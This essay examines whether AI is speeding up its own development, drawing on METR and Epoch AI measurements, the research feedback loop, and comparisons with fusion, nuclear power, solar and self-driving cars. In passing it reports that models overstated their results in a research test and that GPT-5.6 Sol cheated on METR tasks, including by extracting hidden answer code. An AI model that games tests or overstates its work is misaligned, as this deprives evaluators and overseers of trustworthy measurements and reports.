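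Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code that Anthropic published in May 2026, according to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*. Before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025, the share was a few percent. Cunningham and colleagues collect several other measures:

- Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
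- Staff surveyed before the release of Claude Mythos Preview said that AI made them about four times as productive.
- Technical workers in a METR survey reported smaller gains, of 1.4 to 2 times.
- When Anthropic compared the research decisions of people and models, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026. For models released in 2025, the figure was 50%.

The last result is the most relevant to the loop, because choosing what to try next is a part of research that people often expect to be hard for AI. The productivity figures are weaker evidence, because lines of code are a poor measure of progress and people may misjudge how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that AI is already speeding up the company's development work but can't yet design and build its own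 successor. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic considers it most likely that AI will continue to speed up engineering while people remain in control of research.

AI has done less well in tests of independent research. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain respectively, and both overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether AI can invent one.

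*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but both studies suggest that AI is better at carrying out research than at deciding what would count as a good answer. Models have improved since the experiments began.

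METR's investigation of Anthropic measured AI's effect on progress itself. If AI caused about 80% of the company's 1.9-fold acceleration, as METR guesses, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If AI caused less than half of it, as Tadepalli believes, the figure would be below 1.5. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that METR's findings persuaded several forecasters to expect faster progress. One of them, the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), cited an estimate of the speed-up at one company as its main evidence.

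### Why faster coding does not speed up research equally

Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code, but its models did not improve eight times as fast. Part of the reason is that coding is only one of the things researchers do. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, all of the work together becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. Coding then takes 5% of the original total and the other work still takes 60%, so the researcher finishes in 65% of the time, or about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the researcher would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

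Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. With Tadepalli's exponent of 0.55 for labour, researchers who work 1.5 times as fast produce software progress only about 1.3 times as fast. The same formula suggests that the 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's estimate would require labour about 2.6 times as productive. That productivity gain is smaller than Anthropic's staff reported but larger than workers reported in METR's survey.

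Similar limits apply to the software. If a model's training cost is split equally between two processes and AI makes only one of them cheaper, the total can't fall by more than half. Some parts also have limited room to improve. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the easiest parts and progress then slows until AI can help with the rest.

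But the formula also shows how acceleration could arrive suddenly. If AI makes 40% of the work eight times as fast, the work as a whole goes 1.5 times as fast. At 80%, it goes 3.3 times as fast, and at 100%, eight times. Speeding up the final tasks therefore makes the most difference, so a large effect could still follow small early ones. Building a model takes data scientists, systems engineers and safety teams as well as programmers, and some of their jobs may be much harder for AI to take over.

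### Whether the loop is strong enough

The technology writer Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself. He argues that this feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. He draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of people and chips stayed the same.

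The calculation assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the next tripling of efficiency will take three times as much effort. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points on Epoch AI's capability index. For AI to supply the necessary effort by itself, a seven-point gain must triple the amount of research done, which takes an increase of about 15% per point.

Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported for their own work, each point multiplies productivity by the 16th root of 4, a gain of about 9%. Seven points would then raise research effort 1.9-fold instead of threefold.

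Multiplying the three parts of the calculation gives the strength of the loop, which is the further improvement that eventually follows from each 1% improvement in software. A self-sustaining loop needs a strength of 1. The result depends heavily on how much AI has sped up research:

| Assumed speed-up of research | Gain per index point | Strength of the loop | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
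| 4-fold, from Anthropic's staff | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8-fold |
| 2-fold, the top of METR's survey | 4.4% | 0.28 | 3.6-fold |
| 1.7-fold, from METR's findings on Anthropic | 3.4% | 0.22 | 4.6-fold |
| 1.4-fold, the bottom of METR's survey | 2.1% | 0.14 | 7.3-fold |

A gap of 5 to 10 is therefore reasonable if the true speed-up is well below fourfold. The two surveys also measured people's productivity, which overstates the effect on research because experiments still require compute. If labour has become twice as productive and has an exponent of 0.55, the gap is about 6.5. The authors' gap of less than two is based on the most generous speed-up and doesn't account for the compute that experiments require.

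A higher estimate of r would strengthen the case for the loop only to a limited extent. The calculation depends on how many index points a year come from better software. The best models have gained about 14 points a year, partly from larger training runs. Even if all 14 points had come from better software, the loop would need a gain of about 8% per point, and only the fourfold speed-up would be enough.

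The best reply to Naam is that the loop is getting stronger, so an average over 16 points understates what each new point adds. Suppose the first eight points made research 1.5 times as productive and the next eight raised that to four times. The gain would still average 9% per point over all 16, but it would average 13% over the last eight, close to the level the loop needs to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has probably been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), say the most uncertain part of the model is the effect of better AI on the speed of research.

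The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason to expect a sudden increase. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 it had solved a Millennium problem. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models do well, because progress in both often comes from persistently trying many fairly simple ideas. The comparison is weaker for ideas that need a large training run to test, because checking a proof takes much less computation. Epoch AI's experiment also counts against his argument, because the models could run and score their own experiments and still fell far short of the human method.

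Even a loop that can't sustain itself could speed up AI progress, because it multiplies the effect of the chips and researchers that companies are still adding. With a strength of 0.56, a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.56%, which leads to another 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Software would eventually improve more than twice as fast as without AI's help. With a strength between 0.1 and 0.2, as Naam's estimate implies, it would improve only 11% to 25% faster. In both cases, progress would accelerate until it reached the new pace, and would hold that pace only while companies kept adding chips and researchers at the same rate.

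## How well past trends and other technologies predict what comes next

AI sceptics rely largely on a comparison with fusion, while people who expect a steady pace extrapolate from measured trends. Researchers have tested trend forecasts on dozens of technologies, and the target dates of many old AI predictions have passed, so there is some evidence about how far to trust each method.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

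Reference-class reasoning means predicting a new case from the record of similar ones. Someone planning a new kitchen could add up the time each job should take, or ask how long other people's kitchens took. The second method usually gives a better estimate because those totals include delays that nobody plans for.

Few technologies closely resemble AI, so a forecast depends on which ones it is compared with. Comparing AI with large public energy projects suggests long delays, while comparing it with information technologies suggests decades of exponential improvement. Even a narrow class of technologies can contain opposite outcomes. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) shows this with three sources of electricity. Over 150 years, the inflation-adjusted price of coal moved up and down by a factor of about three, with no long-term trend. Electricity from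 American nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Nuclear and solar power came into use within two years of each other, but a forecaster in 1960 who treated them as one class would have learned almost nothing about either.

Memory also distorts which technologies people compare with AI. Famously delayed technologies come to mind easily because people made grand promises about them. Few people know that polyester fibre became about 11% cheaper every year for more than a decade, yet such successes are common. Of the 66 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's collection, 53 showed a statistically significant fall in cost.

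### Technologies that stalled and technologies that kept improving

Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, began carrying passengers in 1976 at twice the speed of sound. It crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, less than half the usual time. The engineering worked, but Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than slower jets, its sonic boom kept it off most routes over land, and too few people would pay for the extra speed. Only 14 entered airline service. The airlines retired it in 2003, after a fatal crash in 2000 and a fall in demand, and nothing has replaced it.

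The American moon programme stalled when its funding fell. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini uses it as his main example of a misleading trend in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025). He reports that NASA's share of the federal budget rose from 0.1% in 1958 to about 1% in 1961 and about 4% in 1965, then halved within five years and never recovered. Someone who extended the trend in 1965 would have expected a lunar base. Twelve people walked on the moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has since. The landings earned no money, so they depended on voters' willingness to keep paying.

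The first commercial nuclear fission plant opened in 1956, and by the mid-1990s fission supplied about 17% of the world's electricity. Its share has since fallen to about 9%. Regulators tightened safety rules, builders took longer to finish each plant, and interest on their loans accumulated. For several decades, experts underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three. Britain's Hinkley Point reactor, which its builders once planned to start up in 2023, is still under construction.

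The cost of transistors, by contrast, fell by about 39% a year over the 37 years in Farmer and Lafond's data, or roughly 100-million-fold. The cost of solar modules has fallen more slowly, by about 10% a year since 1980, but still faster than many energy planners expected. One optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar panels supplying 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Their share had already risen from about 1% in 2015 to about 7% in 2024. Manufacturers make both products in enormous numbers, so they can try many small improvements, and both products found buyers while they were still expensive. The first practical use of solar cells was on a satellite in 1958, when a watt of capacity cost hundreds of dollars.

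### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are probably the most popular comparison for language models after fusion. Nintil, a science and technology blog, once predicted that some language model enthusiasts would be disappointed, as people were with self-driving cars, which had also seemed very close many years earlier.

Companies developing self-driving cars missed their target dates. Google began its project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, three years after Brin's date. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened a small service in one city in 2025.

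Waymo's weekly rides then rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, which calculated that the same growth rate would bring them to a million by early 2026. The actual number in May 2026 was 500,000, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). At the earlier rate, it would have been about 1.5 million. In November, Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) still put the number at just over half a million. The service is growing in some places, though, including California, where weekly rides reached a record of about 357,000 in September, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). The cars drove nearly half of their miles there without a passenger.

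The cars also appear to be safer than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, because companies must also report scrapes that most drivers would ignore. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and slightly more than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes.

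But Waymo draws its human benchmarks from surface streets, and its cars have had more trouble on freeways. The company had been working toward freeway driving since 2009 and first offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", according to Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Waymo paused the rides in May 2026 to improve how its software handles construction zones and flooded roads, and resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On November 5, three cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but California banned Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, and the company stopped freeway rides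 in every market, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

Self-driving cars arrived several years late, and they now work well in ordinary conditions but still fail in rare ones. Their history therefore fits neither a technology that never arrives nor smooth exponential growth.

| Technology | What it achieved | What happened next | Main reason |
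|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliners | Regular flights from 1976 | Airlines withdrew them in 2003 | High running costs and few customers |
| Crewed moon landings | 12 people on the moon by 1972 | No landings since | Funding fell, and landings earned nothing |
| Nuclear fission | Commercial power from 1956 | Share of electricity peaked in the 1990s | Rising costs and tighter regulation |
| Transistors | Working product by the 1950s | Exponential improvement for decades | Buyers at every stage and room to shrink |
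| Solar modules | Use on satellites from 1958 | Exponential improvement for decades | Buyers at every stage and mass production |
| Self-driving cars | Driverless public service from 2020 | Fast growth, then a freeway ban | Rare and unusual situations |

These six familiar cases show that a technology can work and still stop advancing because of its cost, its customers or its regulators, though they can't show how often technologies stall. AI companies have had paying customers at every stage, as makers of transistors and solar modules did. But their training costs are rising even faster than NASA's budget did in the 1960s, and AI agents, like self-driving cars, have difficulty with unusual situations.

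### The record of predictions about AI

Early predictions about AI were much too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In the 1970s, as Carlini recalls, another founder, Marvin Minsky, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.

Since about 2012, the larger errors in predicting AI progress have mostly been underestimates. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *On being wrong about AI* that hardly anyone, including most AI experts, foresaw how capable neural networks would become. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about powerful AI for years, seems to have expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to intelligence. Scaling up neural networks achieved more than either he or Aaronson had expected.

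Carlini says that until about 2021 he regarded language models as toys. He was fairly certain that a program trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. By March 2025 he had changed his mind, and he listed limits that other people still believed in, such as that language models could not learn from a few examples, outperform their training data or reason beyond a fixed number of steps. He cited results that already partly contradicted all of these claims. The last limit he listed, and the only one he thought might hold, was that models could not produce new knowledge. Models disproved this in 2026 by solving open mathematical problems.

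A missed release date for one product is poor evidence about a whole field, but people can easily mistake such a delay for a plateau. Anthropic had said it would probably release Claude 3.5 Opus in late 2024. It still had not done so in March 2025, and Carlini wondered whether the model was unimpressive. Anthropic never released it, but within about a year the company had much stronger models.

The best systematic evidence comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people answered questions about risks to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant subjects and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results of the first 38 questions to resolve. They included these four on AI benchmarks:

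| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

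Four questions are a small sample, and their answers are closely related, so this may be one large surprise rather than four separate ones. The forecasters expected too much of climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts.

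Individual forecasters in the tournament, even those who knew the subject well, also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The algorithm had an advantage, because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, a study of technology journalism, similarly finds that MIT's *Technology Review* did poorly at picking breakthroughs from new science. The study suggests watching for products whose measured performance is already improving quickly, as it did for decades in electronic components.

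Forecasts of AI progress may not keep being too low, because forecasters who have learned from past underestimates may overcorrect. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal data suggests that some forecasts for 2026 were already too high. Carlini thinks most people are too certain either way. For *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), he asked his readers to give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and concluded that they were probably overconfident.

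### How far ahead a trend can predict

Researchers test trend forecasting by using only the data up to a past year, such as 1980, to forecast the following years, then comparing the forecast with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas this way on 62 technologies. Two simple ones, Moore's law and Wright's law, did best. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. In Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. A more complicated formula combining both laws fitted past data well but forecast badly.

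Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, because production usually grows exponentially too. If total production doubles every two years and cost falls 10% a year, then cost also falls 19% with each doubling, and the two laws give the same forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that their errors also tend to be in the same direction and of similar size. Their forecasts would differ only if production stopped growing so fast. Moore's law would still predict a fall of 10% a year, while Wright's law would predict a slower one. Similarly, AI compute has grown exponentially throughout the period of rapid progress, so a chart of capability against time cannot show what would happen if compute grew more slowly.

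Farmer and Lafond worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treat progress as a random walk with drift:

log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change, and the shock is each year's random departure from it. Shocks accumulate because each year starts from wherever the last one ended. After an unexpectedly bad year, cost follows a new trend line from a higher level instead of returning to the old one.

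Let K be the typical size of a yearly shock, τ the number of years ahead and m the number of years of past data. Independent shocks partly cancel out, so over τ years they add up to about K√τ. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from only m years, which gives an error of about K/√m per year, or τK/√m after τ years. Adding the squares of the two errors and taking the square root gives

typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

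With ten years of data, the error is about 2.0 times the yearly noise for a forecast three years ahead, and about 4.5 times for one ten years ahead. Accumulated yearly noise causes most of the error in short-range forecasts, while uncertainty about the drift causes most of it when a forecast covers more years than the data.

| Years of past data | Error 3 years ahead, in units of K | Error 10 years ahead, in units of K |
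|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

For transistors, K is 0.24 on a natural logarithmic scale. A forecaster with ten years of data and the right drift would predict a 148-fold fall in cost over the next ten years, with a typical error of a factor of 2.9 either way, so the actual fall would usually be between about 50- and 430-fold. That range is wide, but even its lower end is a large fall. Solar modules improve more slowly, so noise is larger relative to the trend. They would be expected to improve 2.7-fold over ten years, with a typical range of 1.4- to 5.3-fold.

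Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on more than 6,000 forecasts, made up to 20 years ahead using only the previous five years of changes. Errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs. With ten years of data, allowing for these runs raises the expected error from 2.0 to about 2.5 times the yearly noise for a forecast three years ahead, and from 4.5 to about 5.9 times for one ten years ahead. Forecasts were more accurate with more past data, which suggests that most technologies improved at a fairly constant rate. Trends sometimes changed suddenly, but not sharply or often enough to make forecasting useless.

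Forecasters can project AI progress from about seven years of data, starting in 2019, or from only the two years since reasoning models appeared. Using only the last two years gives a larger error because there is less data. Using all seven reduces the error if the underlying rate of progress stayed the same, but makes the forecast too low if reasoning models raised that rate permanently.

The results probably also make trends look more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, among them nuclear electricity. This could have removed technologies whose costs fell for a time and then rose, which a forecaster would not have known to exclude while costs were still falling. Technologies that never reached the market, such as fusion power, have no price history and could not be included. Even for the technologies that did improve,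 forecasts more than about 11 years ahead tended to predict slightly faster progress than occurred. All these data measure cost, whereas forecasts of AI mostly extend trends in test scores and time horizons.

Trends in use are less dependable than trends in cost, as Waymo's ride numbers suggest. Farmer and Lafond warned about this, and their own extrapolation became an example. In 2015, they extended the growth of solar power and found it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. That was far too high, since solar supplied about 7% of electricity in 2024 and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. However, the International Energy Agency's scenario for 2050 now looks too low.

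### Why a coming slowdown is hard to see

Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, with growth that is exponential at first, slows as it approaches a ceiling and then levels off. The standard example is the logistic curve:

level = ceiling / (1 + e<sup>−k(t − t₀)</sup>)

Here k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the time at which the level reaches half its ceiling. Long before t₀, the curve is almost exactly exponential. The percentage by which it falls below a true exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached, so at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below it.

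Suppose two technologies start at a level of 1 and at first double every year, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of a million. After five years they stand at 31 and 32, a difference that a yearly shock like those in transistor prices would hide. After ten years they stand at about 510 and 1,020, and after 15 at 970 and 31,700. By the time the first curve has clearly bent, the technology is about halfway to its ceiling and has only about one doubling left. An analyst who fits an S-curve before then will get an estimate of the ceiling that depends almost entirely on noise.

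Forecasts can be more accurate when physics sets a known limit. Coal plants turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so even an extraordinary improvement to two-thirds would only halve the fuel needed. Carlini makes the same point with towers and hot-air balloons, which can bring people closer to the moon but, under known physical laws, can never reach it. Nobody has found a comparable law for language models, so their limit could be near or very far away.

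A field can also keep improving after one of its methods reaches a limit. Vacuum tubes could never have shrunk to a million per square inch, but engineers replaced them with transistors, and computers continued to improve. A long exponential trend can consist of several S-curves, each taking over as the last one flattens. Whether progress continues then depends on when the next method arrives, and a smooth chart of past progress gives little indication of that.

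### How much weight each method deserves

In 1993, the physicist Richard Gott proposed a rule for roughly estimating how long a trend will last when only its age is known. If the present is a random moment in the trend's life, a trend that has lasted T years has a T / (T + t) chance of lasting at least another t years. Rapid progress in language models is about seven years old, so the rule would give it a 64% chance of lasting until 2030 and a 41% chance of lasting another ten years. In 1978, the rule would have given tokamaks a 60% chance of keeping their pace until 1984, but their progress slowed before then. Moore's law was ten years old in 1975 and roughly held for another 40 years, although the rule would have given it only a 20% chance of doing so.

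These percentages are only a starting point, because people know much more about AI than the age of its trend. For the next two or three years, the measured trend deserves more weight than any comparison with other technologies. Trend forecasts have done well over that period for many technologies, and expert judgement has often done worse. Over longer periods, forecast errors grow and the trend is more likely to break, so the comparisons become more useful. They don't help much with dates, but they show what usually ends a trend in a technology that already works: customers who will not pay more, funders who lose interest, regulators who object, or rare failures that are expensive to remove. Forecasters can check for all of these in AI before progress measurably slows.

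## Whether measured progress is speeding up or slowing down

Measured trends are the best guide to AI progress over the next two or three years, but only if they are clear. Several measures began to rise faster in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, and progress at Anthropic may have sped up again since October 2025. If the 2024 speedup was the only one, AI moved from one steady pace to a faster one, but a second speedup so soon afterwards would be much stronger evidence of continuing acceleration.

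### The time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes at a given success rate, roughly tripled each year before 2024, doubling about every seven and a half months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a page that collects METR's figures, lists METR's current estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. Even a doubling time of 158 days means about fivefold growth each year, so the speedup is unlikely to be due to chance.

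Most of the increase came with reasoning models. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-4 could complete four-minute tasks in March 2023, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, could complete 40-minute tasks in December 2024. The horizon doubled about every six months between those two models, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 12 hours in February 2026.

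| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
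| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

METR's data file had no newer models in early October 2026, so forecasters estimate those models' time horizons from their scores on other tests. In November, Naam reported in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, had used Anthropic's internal index to estimate a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. Naam's own comparisons imply about nine hours at an 80% success rate. Both figures assume that the old relationship between index scores and time horizons still holds.

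Whether a new model appears to be ahead of the trend can depend on the success rate used. Claude Opus 4.6 came about three months after Opus 4.5, and its 50% horizon was 2.4 times as long, but its 80% horizon was only 1.4 times as long. Doubling every 129 days would have made each about 1.6 times as long. Todd found Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at 50%, though well within the margin of error, and on or slightly below it at 80%. The choice of success rate can also reverse the ranking of two models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had about half the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 but a longer 80% horizon.

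After METR published its result for Mythos Preview, Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. The curve that METR fits gives a rough idea of what such data might look like:

odds of success = (50% horizon / task length)<sup>β</sup>

The exponent β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For Mythos Preview, the two published horizons imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, the model would succeed 95% of the time on tasks of about 27 minutes and 99% on tasks of about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

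These low figures support Marcus's point about reliability, but they are not evidence that progress is slower. If β stays the same, the horizons at all success rates grow by the same factor. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% and expects the same at higher success rates.

Doubts about the human times also matter more for the length of the horizon than for its growth. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed too few people, from too narrow a group. If those people took ten times as long as a typical expert would, every horizon would be ten times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. At the current pace, AI would make up the tenfold difference in about 14 months. An error would create a false acceleration only if it affected the longest tasks much more than the others. This is possible, since METR uses experts' estimates for some tasks that lack reliable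 human times.

### Too few hard tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Only five of the 228 tasks in its collection take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31, but acknowledged even then that the newest models failed relatively few tasks in the larger collection (METR, 2026).

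When a model fails so few of the tests, they set a reasonable lower limit on its ability but hardly any upper limit. For Opus 4.6, the top of the confidence interval is 11 times the bottom, a difference of about 15 months of progress at the current pace. David Rein of METR told people who saw a sudden acceleration in this result that the measurement was "extremely noisy". Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real.

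A small number of tasks could distort estimates even when models were much weaker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The essay *How to game the METR plot* attributes the low estimate to the model's failure on all six tasks that take two to four hours. Most of the six came from cybersecurity contests, and developers may have avoided training models for such contests because the skills are dangerous. A developer that did train for them could therefore have raised its model's horizon sharply without improving the model much at anything else.

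Cheating has made the newest models harder still to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts, as Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, explains:

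| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

The difference between the lowest and highest figures equals 19 months of progress at the current pace. METR considers none of them reliable. Undetected cheating would make progress look faster than it is. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure could hide some real ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update, reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

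### One line or two

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts many benchmarks on one scale, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. Scores from models tested on both an old benchmark and a harder new one link the two, so the index can keep rising after the old benchmark saturates.

The index has risen about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. According to Naam, every five points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would double the horizon every 130 days, almost exactly METR's estimate. But this agreement only weakly supports METR's estimate, because the five-point rule comes from the same models that METR tested.

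To find out whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the index, METR's horizon and two other measures. As in the tests of price trends for older technologies, it fitted each curve only to data up to a certain date and checked its predictions, here for the following six months. It then added another result and repeated the test.

For the three measures that sped up, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. The reasoning models started higher, and their line was about two to three times as steep.

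The higher starting point alone could make a steady pace look like acceleration. Suppose a model's score rises ten points a year, except that a new training method adds a single extra ten points halfway through:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 |

A single line through all six scores rises 12.6 points a year, although the scores rose only ten points a year both before and after the jump. Extending that line would overestimate future scores. Epoch AI's two lines allow for such a jump, and the later line is still steeper. The introduction of reasoning models therefore seems to have raised the rate of progress as well as the level.

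It is less clear whether the rate has kept rising since then. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted the data nearly as well as two straight lines, which describe a single change from a steady pace to a faster one. Epoch AI therefore does not give a precise growth rate. Earlier data had favoured a steady pace. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizon much better than a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinitely steep on a particular date.

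Developers' choices about training may also explain part of the change. All three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. WeirdML, the programming test that showed no acceleration, restricts models in ways that developers have not trained them for. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The gains in programming and mathematics are real, but the index may overstate how much faster AI is improving in general.

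### Anthropic's progress since October 2025

The best evidence of a second increase is METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so an unchanged rate is very unlikely if the scores are a fair measure. METR is less certain than this interval implies and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

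One company's progress can speed up while the industry's best models keep improving at the same rate. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. If a company starts ten points behind and draws level in a year when the leaders gain their usual 14, it gains 24 points, or 1.7 times as many. Marcus also points out that Mythos Preview was far ahead of earlier models on METR's chart but not far from the trend on Epoch AI's broader index.

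Catching up can't explain progress that Anthropic made after taking the lead. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. METR could include these models only because Anthropic gave it access, and no outsider has comparable results for OpenAI or Google. The whole industry may therefore have sped up again, but there isn't enough public data to confirm it.

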